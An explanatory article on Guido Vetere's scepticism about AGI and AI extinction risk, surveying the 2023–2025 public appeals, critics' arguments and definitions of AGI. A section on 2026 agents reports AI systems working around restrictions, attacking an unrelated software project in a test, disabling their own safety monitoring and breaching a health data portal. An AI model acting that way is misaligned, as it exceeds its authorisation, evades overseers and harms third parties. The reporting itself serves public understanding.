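# Guido Vetere's scepticism about artificial general intelligence and AI extinction risk

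## Who is Guido Vetere, and which claims about AI was he answering?

Guido Vetere is an Italian philosopher and linguist who runs an artificial intelligence company and writes about the technology for the general public. He is sceptical of the idea of artificial general intelligence and of warnings that AI may drive humanity to extinction. He has published most of his writing on these subjects in Italian. The background to it is a series of public appeals that scientists, company heads and celebrities signed between 2023 and 2025.

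### A linguist in the AI business

Vetere earned his degree in philosophy of language at Sapienza University in Rome under the linguist Tullio De Mauro, and wrote his dissertation on computational linguistics. According to Translated's *Guido Vetere*, a profile on a translation company's research site, he then spent most of his career at IBM Italia, where he led the Center for Advanced Studies in Rome and Trento. He later became an adjunct professor of artificial intelligence at Guglielmo Marconi University. His research interests include logic, knowledge representation and automated reasoning, which belong to an older branch of AI in which people write down facts and rules and a program derives conclusions from them. Today's chatbots learn from examples instead.

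He now heads Isagog, which De Biase (2026), in *Guido Vetere e la libertà di scelta nel mondo dell'AI*, describes as an AI "boutique" that Vetere founded. Vetere therefore has a commercial interest in the industry he judges, though it is hard to say which way this should bias him. He has little reason to tell customers that AI is useless, but as the head of a small firm he may gain if they doubt that the largest models will soon do everything. His arguments have to be judged on their merits either way, but his interest is relevant because critics of the extinction warnings often bring up the commercial interests of the people who issue them.

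Vetere writes a blog for a wider public, *Cervelli nella vasca* ("Brains in the vat"), on Nòva100, the technology site of the business daily *Il Sole 24 Ore*. The title refers to a philosophical thought experiment in which scientists keep a brain alive in a vat and feed it false signals. In Vetere's motto for the blog, the vat is a flask full of words. In *Chi sono* ("Who I am"), he says only that he works on language and technology. Between December 2025 and July 2026 he wrote about a mathematical account of language models, the bad reputation of negation, the word "sycophant", and the Frankfurt doctorate of Alex Karp, co-founder of the data company Palantir.

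The blog is still active. *Confessioni neurosimboliche di un modello linguistico* (Vetere, 2026), posted in September 2026, recounts a conversation with Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5.5 about a problem in deductive logic, the limits of the model's inferences and ways to formally guarantee that an answer is correct. "Neurosymbolic" systems join a trained neural network to explicit logic or formal rules, a natural interest for someone with Vetere's background. The post also shows that he uses the newest models while criticising what people say about them.

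Vetere also posts on the Nexa list, the public mailing list of the Nexa Center at the Polytechnic of Turin, where Italian scholars discuss digital technology. Vetere (2025) announced there on 14 February 2025 that his book *Intelligenze aliene* ("Alien intelligences") was out. He called it a slim book that tries to connect generative AI with the field's origins and with open questions in twentieth-century philosophy of language. An enlarged edition, *Incontri ravvicinati. Intelligenze aliene*, followed in 2026 and opens with criticism of the habit of treating machines as persons. De Biase credits the new edition to the thousands of readers the first one attracted. He is a sympathetic source, since Vetere had named him as moderator of the book's launch in Rome.

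### Three terms

A large language model (LLM) is a program that developers train on large amounts of text to produce language. During training, the program predicts the next fragment of a text, compares its prediction with the actual fragment and adjusts its internal numbers, repeating this many billions of times. The finished model writes by predicting one fragment after another. Companies usually train it further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. ChatGPT and Claude both run on such models.

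Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a proposed AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. The definition is not settled. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) sets a higher standard, requiring systems "competitive with humanity's best at almost any task". A machine could equal an average office worker at most things and still fall far short of that standard.

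An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Such a loss includes futures in which people survive but no longer have any say over what happens to them.

### The three appeals

The first appeal came from the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit that campaigns against the dangers of AI. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the pause letter for short, is dated 22 March and was circulating widely a week later. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4, OpenAI's newest model, had been released about a week before the letter's date. The letter called for a public and verifiable pause that included all the key developers, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange the pause quickly.

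The signatories' two main reasons were that AI systems were becoming "human-competitive at general tasks" and that the laboratories were in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. They asked whether people ought to let machines flood the information channels with propaganda, to automate away all the jobs, to develop nonhuman minds that might replace them, or to risk losing control of civilisation. The word "extinction" does not appear in the text. The signatories did not want unelected technology leaders to decide these questions. They also quoted OpenAI's statement that independent review before training might become important "at some point", and replied that the point had arrived.

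During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. The signatories also asked lawmakers for new regulatory authorities, tracking of large pools of computing power, watermarks to tell synthetic material from real, liability for harm that AI causes, and public money for safety research.

The signatories said they did not want to halt AI development in general, and the Future of Life Institute added in its answers to questions that systems already on the market could stay in use. The letter does not define "more powerful than GPT-4", but the institute also said that a pause could apply to training runs above some threshold of total computation.

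Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, and the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell were among the first to sign. The institute's staff had written the text in consultation with experts including Bengio and Russell; the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign. Pranksters added false names in the first days, and the institute admitted this and then tightened its checks. The number of signatures eventually passed 31,000.

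Two months later, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk*. The signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They proposed no measures, gave no date and did not describe how extinction would happen. The center kept the statement short to make it easier for experts to voice concern about the most severe risks, and to let them see how many others shared that concern.

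Goudarzi (2023) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that more than 350 people had signed the statement by the day of publication. They included Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, two of the scientists behind modern neural networks, and the heads of the leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) noted that Meta's leaders had not signed, and also called it crucial to address the harms AI already does. The executives' signatures can be read as unusually frank, since companies seldom warn that their product might kill everyone, or as a very effective way to advertise how powerful the product is. The statement alone is not enough to determine which reading is right.

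In the third appeal, on 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. Its press release, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks. The institute now dates this copy of the release to March 2026. Instead of the six-month limit of 2023, the signatories wanted the prohibition to last until there was broad scientific consensus that the work could proceed safely and controllably, and strong public support. Russell said this was not a ban in the usual sense but a demand for adequate safety measures.

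AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) reported more than 700 initial signatories, and the institute later counted over 134,000. Hinton and Bengio signed again, joined by Prince Harry, the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. The institute published a poll of Americans with the call. Only 5% of respondents supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, overstated the result when he concluded that 95% "don't want a race to superintelligence", because people can want some regulation, or have no opinion, without opposing such a race. The poll's more direct finding was that 64% wanted no superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable.

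### The first objections

Critics answered the pause letter within days. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor did so in AI Snake Oil's *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks*. They agreed that misinformation, work and safety were real problems, but argued that in each case the signatories had picked a speculative version and passed over the one already hurting people:

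- On misinformation, the signatories feared floods of machine-made propaganda. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that spreading propaganda is the hard part, and worried more about people who trust a chatbot's errors. The news site CNET had used an automated tool to draft 77 financial articles and later found mistakes in 41 of them.
- On work, they expected AI to shift power from workers to a few companies well before it abolished all jobs. They pointed to artists whose work the companies had used without payment, and to the people who filtered toxic content for ChatGPT for less than two dollars an hour.
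- On safety, they set the loss of civilisation aside and described attacks that already worked, in which users coaxed confidential details out of chatbots.

They also thought a pause could not work, because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, the know-how was widespread, and a compressed model already ran on a 2020 laptop. Instead, they proposed regulating applications through product safety and consumer protection law.

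Two arguments in their essay have become standard. The distraction argument is that talk of future catastrophe draws attention away from harms AI does now. The industry-interest argument is that talk of all-powerful AI benefits the companies that sell it; Narayanan and Kapoor used the word "criti-hype" for criticism that inflates the product it attacks. The Future of Life Institute replied to the distraction argument that it cared about present harms too, that the two concerns were compatible, and that it had supported the EU's AI Act. That answers a charge of indifference, but the argument is about limited attention, and people can care about both problems while newspapers and ministers deal with only one. However, Narayanan and Kapoor offered no measurements showing that long-term worries had taken resources from other work.

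A second protest came from researchers whom the signatories had cited in support. In 2021 Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell had written a paper on the dangers of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots" after its image of a program that strings words together by probability, without reference to meaning. On 31 March 2023 they distanced themselves from the pause letter. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they attributed the harms of "so-called AI" to the people and corporations that deploy automated systems, and asked regulators to concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour. They endorsed some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarking, but found them "overshadowed by fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that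 cited their research*.

Narayanan and Kapoor had suspected that the letter would benefit AI companies. Mitchell made a more pointed accusation in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, saying that the letter's priorities served the supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which the Musk Foundation was a major donor.

The extinction statement drew similar criticism. On the day it appeared, Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, argued from the history of technology that the greatest risks come from the people who control it. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, an article that the AI Now Institute reposted, extended the industry-interest argument. It argued that if governments believe AI is an all-powerful machine, they will compete to have it first, which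 encourages investment and weakens the case for regulation.

### The quarrel on the Nexa list

Italian scholars had the same dispute. On 29 March 2023 J.C. De Martin of the Polytechnic of Turin forwarded the pause letter to the Nexa mailing list, in a thread he titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. He soon added links to the letter's critics. Vetere also writes on the list, but the positions below are those of other members.

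Andrea Bolioli was thinking of signing. He disliked using GPT-4 as the yardstick but agreed with much of the rest, and he thought nobody could foresee all the risks of systems whose properties emerge only after they are built. He compared the situation to a world that has just invented the car, where everyone may drive without a licence, nobody knows why the engine works, and companies keep selling more powerful models. He wrote that he understood the complaint about hype, but that these systems really existed.

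Daniela Tafani of the University of Pisa called the pause letter an insulting move. She said its promoters spoke of phantom future risks as if they had not noticed the real damage from their own exploitation of people, data and natural resources. She recommended a Belgian open letter whose signatories demanded action against manipulative chatbots after a suicide there. Marco Calamari had nevertheless signed the pause letter. He argued that public initiatives against a clearly identified evil were rare and that a divided camp was bound to lose.

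In her reply, Tafani granted that serious people had signed in good faith, but she made two further objections. The first was that a pause only for systems stronger than GPT-4 came too late, which is fair to the extent that the pause exempted every system already on sale. The second was that the letter replaced legal regulation with a promise of self-regulation, when one should no more rely on a monopolist's benevolence than on that of Adam Smith's butcher. This fits the text less well, because the signatories asked for regulators, liability rules and, if necessary, a government moratorium, although they turned to the laboratories first. But Tafani was worried about the letter's effect, and she thought it was already displacing a real initiative "with great success".

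The argument was still going in April, when Enrico Nardelli forwarded the statement by Bender and her colleagues to the list. Alessandro Marzocchi agreed with their demands and also wanted fully open programs. He said the whole affair was a textbook operation from a marketing point of view.

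## How has Vetere responded to warnings of catastrophe?

Vetere seems to have published nothing in 2023 about the pause letter or the extinction statement. He also stayed out of the Nexa list's discussions of the letter that spring. A reader has to infer his views from an interview he gave that summer, a two-sentence message from 2024 and his 2026 posts about the data company Palantir.

### The interview of July 2023

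The interview appeared in La Voce di New York's *Intelligenza artificiale meraviglie e pericoli* (2023), six weeks after the extinction statement. The journalist asked about jobs, journalism and inequality, and neither the journalist nor Vetere mentioned extinction.

Vetere expected some jobs, including translation, to change, but said that this had always happened and did not have to mean unemployment. He thought much depended on training, and even more on how society shared the wealth that automation produces. With the right choices, translators could leave dishwasher instructions to machines and work on Proust and Kerouac.

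In a 2023 interview, Vetere called it "catastrophic and tendentious" to announce that machines will translate better than humans within a given number of years. In his view, machines produce language very differently from how the human mind works, and can outdo people in quantity but not in the creation of meaning. His criticism did not address whether machines would become too dangerous. Most extinction scenarios presuppose machines that outdo people at nearly everything, so the two issues are related, but Vetere did not draw that connection in the interview.

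Vetere was more worried about the power of multinationals. He said they had accumulated so much over the decades that they had become geopolitical actors, and that AI might speed this up. He called AI technologies inherently centralising because they need computing capacity that only private companies own. He thought the EU's rules could slow the process but would not be enough, since companies can get around any restriction and the rules might hurt small innovative firms more than monopolists. He wanted public institutions to provide the computing power as a common good, so that the value it creates would stay in society. He expected this to work better than purely restrictive regulation, but admitted it would be more complicated.

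In *Un'alternativa a Pause Giant AI Experiments*, posted on the Nexa list, the Pisa computer scientist Giuseppe Attardi (2023) had used similar reasoning to reject the pause letter outright. He wanted public money to speed up AI research outside the companies, and he called a six-month moratorium a fig leaf because researchers without computing power would gain nothing from it. Stefano Maffulli replied that governments, too, are among the few bodies with the data, hardware and skills to build large models. His point also raises a problem for Vetere's proposal, because publicly owned computers could move the power from companies to the state unless outsiders had a real right to use them.

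Vetere and the signatories of the pause letter agreed that large pools of computing power are key to controlling AI, but the signatories wanted regulators to track them, while Vetere wanted the public to own them.

### The message about Amodei

In October 2024 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published a long essay about the good that powerful AI could do. Vetere sent the link to the Nexa list on 15 October, in a message titled *Machines of Loving Grace* (Vetere, 2024). He described the essay as a pamphlet that alternates between humanistic reasonableness and "the usual scientistic naiveties", and found it on the whole "more disturbing than reassuring". Critics call people "scientistic" when they expect science to settle questions outside its reach, such as moral or political ones.

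Vetere gave no reasons. Other members did, but their reasons should not be attributed to him. One said the essay would make pleasant reading as science fiction. Marco Fioretti was disturbed that Amodei still pursued economic growth and even imagined "AI finance ministers and central bankers" who might help countries grow by 10% a year or more. Fioretti also objected to Amodei's wish to understand how powerful AI would affect peace, democracy and freedom, and saw in it a frightening readiness to give up one's own humanity.

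Vetere was disturbed here by what Amodei promised. Amodei had signed the extinction statement the year before, but this essay was mostly about benefits. The word "naiveties" suggests Vetere thought Amodei believed what he wrote. If Vetere had thought Amodei was promoting his product, he would more likely have called the essay calculated.

### Palantir and the seeing stone

In 2026 Vetere returned to the question of who holds the power, this time focusing on Palantir. In March he described the company as little short of Spectre, the criminal organisation in the James Bond stories. His July post, *L'ontologia della pietra veggente* ("The ontology of the seeing stone"; Vetere, 2026), is more technical and fairer to the company.

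Palantir takes its name from the seeing stones in Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*. Vetere recalls that the stones showed only true things, but that whoever controlled one could choose which truths to show and in what order. The selection of real facts that Denethor, the steward of Gondor, saw in his stone drove him to despair.

Vetere then turns to what Palantir calls its Ontology, which is central to a partnership to run open language models from the chipmaker NVIDIA on Palantir's AI platform. The Ontology describes the customer's organisation as a set of objects, relations between them and permitted actions. A hospital's version might contain patients, beds and the action of assigning a patient to a bed. A language model working within the Ontology can make changes only through actions that someone has defined, limited and recorded.

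Vetere likes that every operation has a type, a boundary and a person responsible for it. He calls this an advance in civilisation over a neural "oracle" that answers everything without accounting for its answers. But he adds that it falls short of explainability in the strong sense, which would require being able to retrace the model's inferences step by step.

Vetere objects that Palantir's scheme is closed. In computer science, an ontology is normally a shared, formal description of concepts, written in open standards such as RDF and OWL. The logic of these standards is public, so anyone can work out what follows from a description and check the result with independent tools. Vetere writes that Palantir specifies no such logic, that customers cannot export their scheme to another platform, and that the software performs no automatic deduction. Once an organisation has put its concepts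 and working rules into the scheme, it will find it hard to leave. He thinks the wrong part of the system is open, because NVIDIA's models are open while Palantir keeps closed the layer in which someone decides what exists and what users may do. He would prefer models that customers can replace, even if they are proprietary, and a conceptual layer that customers can always revise.

Knowledge representation is Vetere's own field, so he is well qualified to judge this, although a small company like his also stands to gain if customers prefer open standards. An engineer with access to Palantir's software could check most of his technical claims, which is not true of most predictions about AI. The danger he describes comes from a company with ordinary commercial motives and unusual control over what its customers see, and does not require AGI or a machine with aims of its own.

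### The distraction argument

Vetere's worries about concentrated power make it tempting to count him among the people who make the distraction argument. Set out in steps, it goes like this:

1. The public, the press and governments have limited attention for the dangers of AI.
2. Talk of future catastrophe takes up attention that would otherwise go to the harms AI does now.
3. The present harms are real and the catastrophe is speculative, so the present harms deserve the attention more.
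4. Therefore people should talk much less about catastrophe.

In the interview, Vetere asserted part of the third premise when he said that AI was adding to the power of companies that already had too much. He did not say, there or in his message about Amodei, that the warnings crowd anything out. The claim that the catastrophe is speculative has some support in the Italian press. In *Numerose figure pubbliche chiedono di bandire la superintelligenza artificiale* (2025), a report on the call to prohibit superintelligence, L'Indipendente found the call somewhat alarmist and judged that neither AGI nor superintelligence seemed within the reach of research.

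Others made the claim about attention, and one of the more careful versions came from a regulator. In April 2023 De Martin forwarded the article *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down* to the Nexa list (De Martin 2023), and Daniela Tafani responded with a speech by Alvaro Bedoya, a member of the US Federal Trade Commission. Bedoya worried that ideas of existential threats might distract people from the automated systems that already help decide who gets parole, a job, a loan, a home or a hospital bed. He also feared that companies were using these ideas to justify disclosing less. OpenAI, for example, had cited both competition and safety when it withheld the size, hardware and training data of GPT-4. If Bedoya was right about disclosure, the warnings could do harm even without distracting anyone.

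The political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested the claim about attention in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), published in PNAS. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and registered their plans before collecting data. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, highlighted its immediate effects on society or stressed its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then measured how much participants worried about different kinds of risk. If warnings of catastrophe distract people from present harms, participants who saw the catastrophe headlines should have worried less about those harms.

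The headlines made participants more concerned about catastrophe, but their concern about immediate harms stayed high. Overall, they worried much more about immediate harms than about existential ones.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the argument, in which one fear replaces another in a reader's mind. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because front-page space and ministers' time are limited, and a survey taken after people have read some headlines cannot show which stories editors will put on the front page or which bills ministers will make time for. It also does not address Bedoya's point about secrecy. To rescue the argument, its defenders would need evidence from news coverage, research budgets or the work of parliaments.

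### The industry-interest argument

The industry-interest argument also has three premises:

1. Warnings about all-powerful AI make the companies' products look more powerful than they are.
2. Investors, customers and governments favour companies that they believe to have such products.
3. Many of the people who issue the warnings run or finance these companies.
4. Therefore the warnings serve the companies' interests.

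In the Nexa thread on the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, one member gave an example of the first premise. He complained that the signatories had supported their claim about "human-competitive" AI with research by investors in OpenAI, and so had fed the hype about the products they wanted to slow down. Vetere came closest to this premise when he called forecasts of superhuman translation tendentious, but he did not say whom they favoured. In his post on Palantir, he connects a company's commercial position with the way it builds its product, but he is criticising software and gives no reason there to think that people who warn of extinction are selling something.

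Having an interest in giving a warning does not make the warning false, though critics often conclude that it does. A man who sells fire doors has an interest in telling people that their building is a fire hazard, but he may be right. His motive matters when he offers no evidence and asks people to take his word. The extinction statement was such a case, since readers had little to go on except the signatories' standing, so it is reasonable to give less weight to the heads of the laboratories.

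Other signatories had no company to promote. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI and partly regretted his life's work, according to The Guardian's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton quits Google and warns over dangers* (2023). He also does not fit the picture of an alarmist who overlooks present harms, since he warned of fake images and lost jobs as well as machines more intelligent than people.

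Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote the article that De Martin forwarded, is a researcher at a non-profit institute. He had refused to sign the pause letter because he thought it asked for too little. He expected everyone on Earth to die if someone built a too-powerful AI under present conditions, and he wanted the whole enterprise shut down. It is hard to see how that position would help anyone sell AI products. De Martin granted that one could have legitimate doubts about Yudkowsky and his institute. People who study a danger for a living also have a reputation to protect, but that is different from the commercial interest in the argument.

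In late May 2023, Barbera sent the Nexa list an essay by Yoshua Bengio on how AI might escape human control (Barbera, 2023, *L'intelligenza artificiale è un rischio per la sopravvivenza dell'umanità?*). Bengio argued that machines can have human-level intelligence because brains are biological machines. He added that a computer that could learn as well as a person would generally surpass people, because computers are faster and can copy themselves and pool what the copies learn. He concluded that someone could build a superintelligent AI that pursues goals of its own.

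The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell accepted that brains are machines of a kind. But she replied that human learning is bound up with the social, cultural and evolutionary setting in which people live, and that it is not clear engineers could extract the ability and simply add the advantages of a computer. Her objection is weaker now than it was in 2023, because later models have separated some human skills, such as programming, from anything like a human life. A financial stake in AI companies on Bengio's part would not have made it any stronger or weaker.

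### The agents of 2026

Both arguments date from a time when present harms and loss of control looked like separate subjects. In 2026 the developers themselves reported incidents that are hard to classify as one or the other. These involved agents, which are language models with software that lets them carry out tasks in many steps, for instance by browsing the web and running programs.

Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that its model Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, usually by working around a restriction instead of stopping. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) described a test in which another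 Anthropic model attacked a real, unrelated software project.

These were present harms, though mostly small ones. The agents interfered with other people's systems without the owners' consent. Anthropic called the impact minimal, and the British institute said its test caused no harm.

They were also early signs of loss of control, in a modest sense. The agents did things that their operators had not authorised, and in two cases OpenAI's agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, as ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). OpenAI thought this might be "benign" over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation. But people could still step in, and Anthropic suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The British institute had also switched off the model's cyber safeguards for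 its test, so ordinary users would have used a slightly different model.

Extinction would require systems far more capable than today's, which people could not stop and which had the means to kill on a vast scale.

The incidents make it harder to treat the two kinds of risk as competing for attention, because the same event matters to both a lawyer who works on liability and a researcher who works on controlling AI. They also fit poorly with the argument about industry interests, because few customers want an agent that trespasses on other people's websites, and the British institute is a public body with nothing to sell.

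Fioretti had argued in the 2023 Yudkowsky thread that the real problem was uncontrolled adoption. If people gave software direct control of the wrong buttons, he wrote, they would be exterminating themselves. His argument describes part of what happened in 2026, since people had given the agents access to the web, but it does not cover the cases where an agent got around a limit people had set.

Vetere wrote his Palantir post in July, before most of these reports came out, but it bears on them in two ways. An agent limited to defined, recorded actions has fewer opportunities to do something unauthorised, provided it cannot change the limits or the records. The public also knows about most of the incidents only because the companies holding the records chose to publish them. One of OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian health data portal in June, and the government did not hear of it until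 September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Everything a company discloses may be true, like what Denethor saw in his stone, but the company still decides what outsiders see and when.

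## Why does Vetere say the word "general" in AGI has no clear meaning?

In September 2026, Vetere argued in *Sputiamo sull'AGI* ("Let's spit on AGI") that nobody had explained "general" in a way that would let people recognise an AGI when it arrived (Vetere, 2026).

### The title and the middle letter

The title comes from *Sputiamo su Hegel* ("Let's spit on Hegel"), published in 1970 by the Italian feminist Carla Lonzi. Hegel had described a struggle between a master and a servant, which later thinkers took as a model for every kind of liberation. According to Vetere, Lonzi thought the model did not concern her because it had no place for women, and those it left out had the option of spitting on it. He recommends the same option for AGI, calling it "healthy" in a pun on the Italian words for "healthy" and "salivary".

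Vetere does not explain the analogy. The most likely reading is that people who await AGI and people who say it will never come both assume that AGI is something definite, and that he would rather reject the question of whether it will come.

Of the three words in AGI, Vetere finds only "general" obscure. He writes that "artificial" is clear and that "intelligence" has centuries of debate and a decent set of concepts behind it. He adds that "general" is autological, meaning that it describes itself. This is more of a joke than an argument, since "short" is also autological and nobody has trouble with it.

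Psychologists have given "general" a technical meaning, which shows that the word need not be empty. Early in the twentieth century, Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. He called the shared factor *g*, for general intelligence. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) points out that AI researchers have argued about general intelligence largely without referring to this literature. Spearman's idea does not transfer easily to AGI, because *g* describes how scores vary together across many people and sets no level that a person or a machine must reach.

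### Legg and Hutter's formula

Vetere lines up three definitions, beginning with what he calls the most cited formal one. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published it in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They collected definitions of intelligence from psychologists, looked for what these had in common, and arrived at a sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the sentence into mathematics:

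Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in the set E

The symbols mean the following:

- π is the agent, a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and chooses the next action.
- μ is an environment, a rule that answers each action with an observation and a reward. It could be a game, a puzzle or a maze.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer could in principle simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1.
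- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that describes it.
- Υ(π), the result, is the agent's "universal intelligence".

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight, and every extra bit of complexity halves it. Suppose a simple environment has K = 3 and a complicated one has K = 10. Their weights are 1/8 and 1/1024. An agent that earns the full reward in the simple environment and nothing elsewhere scores 0.125, while one that earns it only in the complicated environment scores about 0.001, or 128 times less.

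Legg and Hutter chose this weighting to reflect Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. It also gives specialists low scores. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue would score very low, because chess is only one fairly complex environment and the machine could do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked would score higher, since it could learn a little in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter remarked that if the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless without human help.

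Vetere correctly objects that nobody can compute the exact measure. The problem is K. Suppose a mathematician finds a 50-bit program that describes an environment. To show that K is 50, she must rule out every shorter program. She can start them all running, but some may run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. Any program still running might yet produce the right description. The 50-bit program shows that K is at most 50, but she has no general way to establish its exact value.

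Legg and Hutter acknowledged this and wrote that they were offering a definition, not a practical test. Other researchers have since looked for workable substitutes. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) is one attempt, and it starts from the premise that the original measure is unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly.

Vetere concludes that the formula gives no practical way to recognise when AGI has arrived. He could have added that this would be true even if K were computable. Υ is a continuous scale from an agent acting at random to a perfect theoretical agent, AIXI, and no point on it is defined as "AGI". Human performance would not obviously provide a threshold either, because Legg and Hutter did not know how people would score and wondered whether some learning algorithms might come close.

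A definition can be clear even if no test can show that something meets it. Legg and Hutter compared their formula with the mathematical definition of a random sequence, which is exact although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence meets it. One can reject the meaning they gave "general", but it is fairly definite: success across every environment a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simple ones.

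### From the workshop to the balance sheet

The second definition, from OpenAI's Charter, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Vetere writes that this moves generality from mathematical abstraction to practical work.

The third is a sum of money. In December 2024 The Information reported the terms under which OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, would treat AGI as achieved. According to the passage quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, OpenAI would have reached AGI only when it had developed systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors were entitled to, about $100 billion. The story reached the Nexa list through *Leaked Documents Show OpenAI Has a Very Clear Definition of ‘AGI’* (Maxwell, 2024), which dates the agreement to 2023.

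Vetere says the three definitions slide from the theory of computation to valuable work and then to "crude profit", and he calls this shift the actual content of the term. The day before, il Giornale had complained in *Tutti aspettano l’AGI, ma nessuno sa davvero cos’è* (2026) that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Yann LeCun and Dario Amodei all use different criteria for AGI. Vetere makes the stronger claim that the meaning has moved in a particular direction.

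The contract is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because it added the profit figure to the Charter's idea rather than replacing it. According to The Decoder's *the true definition of agi is maximum returns*, the agreement described systems that outperform people at most commercially valuable work and then added the financial condition. As heise online's *General artificial intelligence* explained, Microsoft stood to lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI reached AGI, so the two companies needed a condition they could check. A high profit threshold suited Microsoft, since OpenAI was then expecting to lose about $5 billion in 2024. Adding such a condition to a contract does not change what "AGI" means elsewhere, just as a lease can define "winter" as November to March for heating bills without changing the ordinary meaning of the word.

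In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement so that a panel would have to verify any claim that OpenAI had reached AGI. Parties to a contract often handle a vague word this way, by choosing someone to decide whether it applies instead of defining it. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified such a claim or until 2030, whichever came first. By 27 April 2026 Willison was calling the AGI clause "now deceased". Vetere's third definition was therefore already out of date when he wrote in September, though it still shows how widely the word's meaning could vary.

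### Is it bullshit?

Vetere writes that the slide brings the term dangerously close to bullshit, in the sense the American philosopher Harry Frankfurt defined in *On Bullshit*. Frankfurt distinguished the liar, who pays attention to the truth because he wants to hide it, from the bullshitter, who does not care whether what he says is true as long as it has the effect he wants. Vetere paraphrases this as talk with a "loose" relation to its truth conditions, the circumstances that would make it true. If nobody can say what would make "we will have AGI in three years" true, nobody can show that the speaker is wrong.

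The comparison works well against people who announce AGI and switch definitions when challenged. But Frankfurt's account is about speakers' attitudes, and Vetere's three definitions are little evidence of those. Legg and Hutter took great care over truth conditions. The profit clause, which seems to disgust Vetere most, is in one respect the most concrete of the three, because accountants can count profits. However, the reported wording required only the ability to generate them, which would have left much room for legal dispute. A better objection to the clause is that it used the name of a mental capacity for a commercial result.

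Vetere connects the language of AGI with money here, but he does not make the industry-interest argument, since he makes no accusation against the people who warn of extinction.

### The heap

Vetere then grants that AI systems' performance is extraordinary in translation, programming, text and images, scientific analysis and mathematics. He thinks the best results come from a whole apparatus of training methods, tools and checks, not from the language model alone. He expects the reply that human intelligence works this way too, since nobody proves theorems without years of specific training. He agrees, but asks how many skills are enough if generality consists in adding up and integrating particular skills. He also asks which added ability would turn a collection of intelligent functions into a general intelligence.

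Vetere's argument is a version of the ancient sorites paradox, with skills in place of grains of sand. The paradox is named after the Greek word for a heap. One grain of sand is not a heap, and adding a single grain never seems to turn something that is not a heap into one. But if that is right at every step, a million grains are not a heap either, which is absurd.

If Vetere's question were used to argue that AGI is impossible, the same reasoning would also show that people are not generally intelligent, since one could start with an educated adult and remove one skill at a time. The question is a stronger objection to the idea that AGI will arrive at a particular moment. If "general" has no sharp boundary, there may be no specific day on which a laboratory achieves AGI, and a forecast that gives a year for AGI is incomplete until the forecaster says what counts as general.

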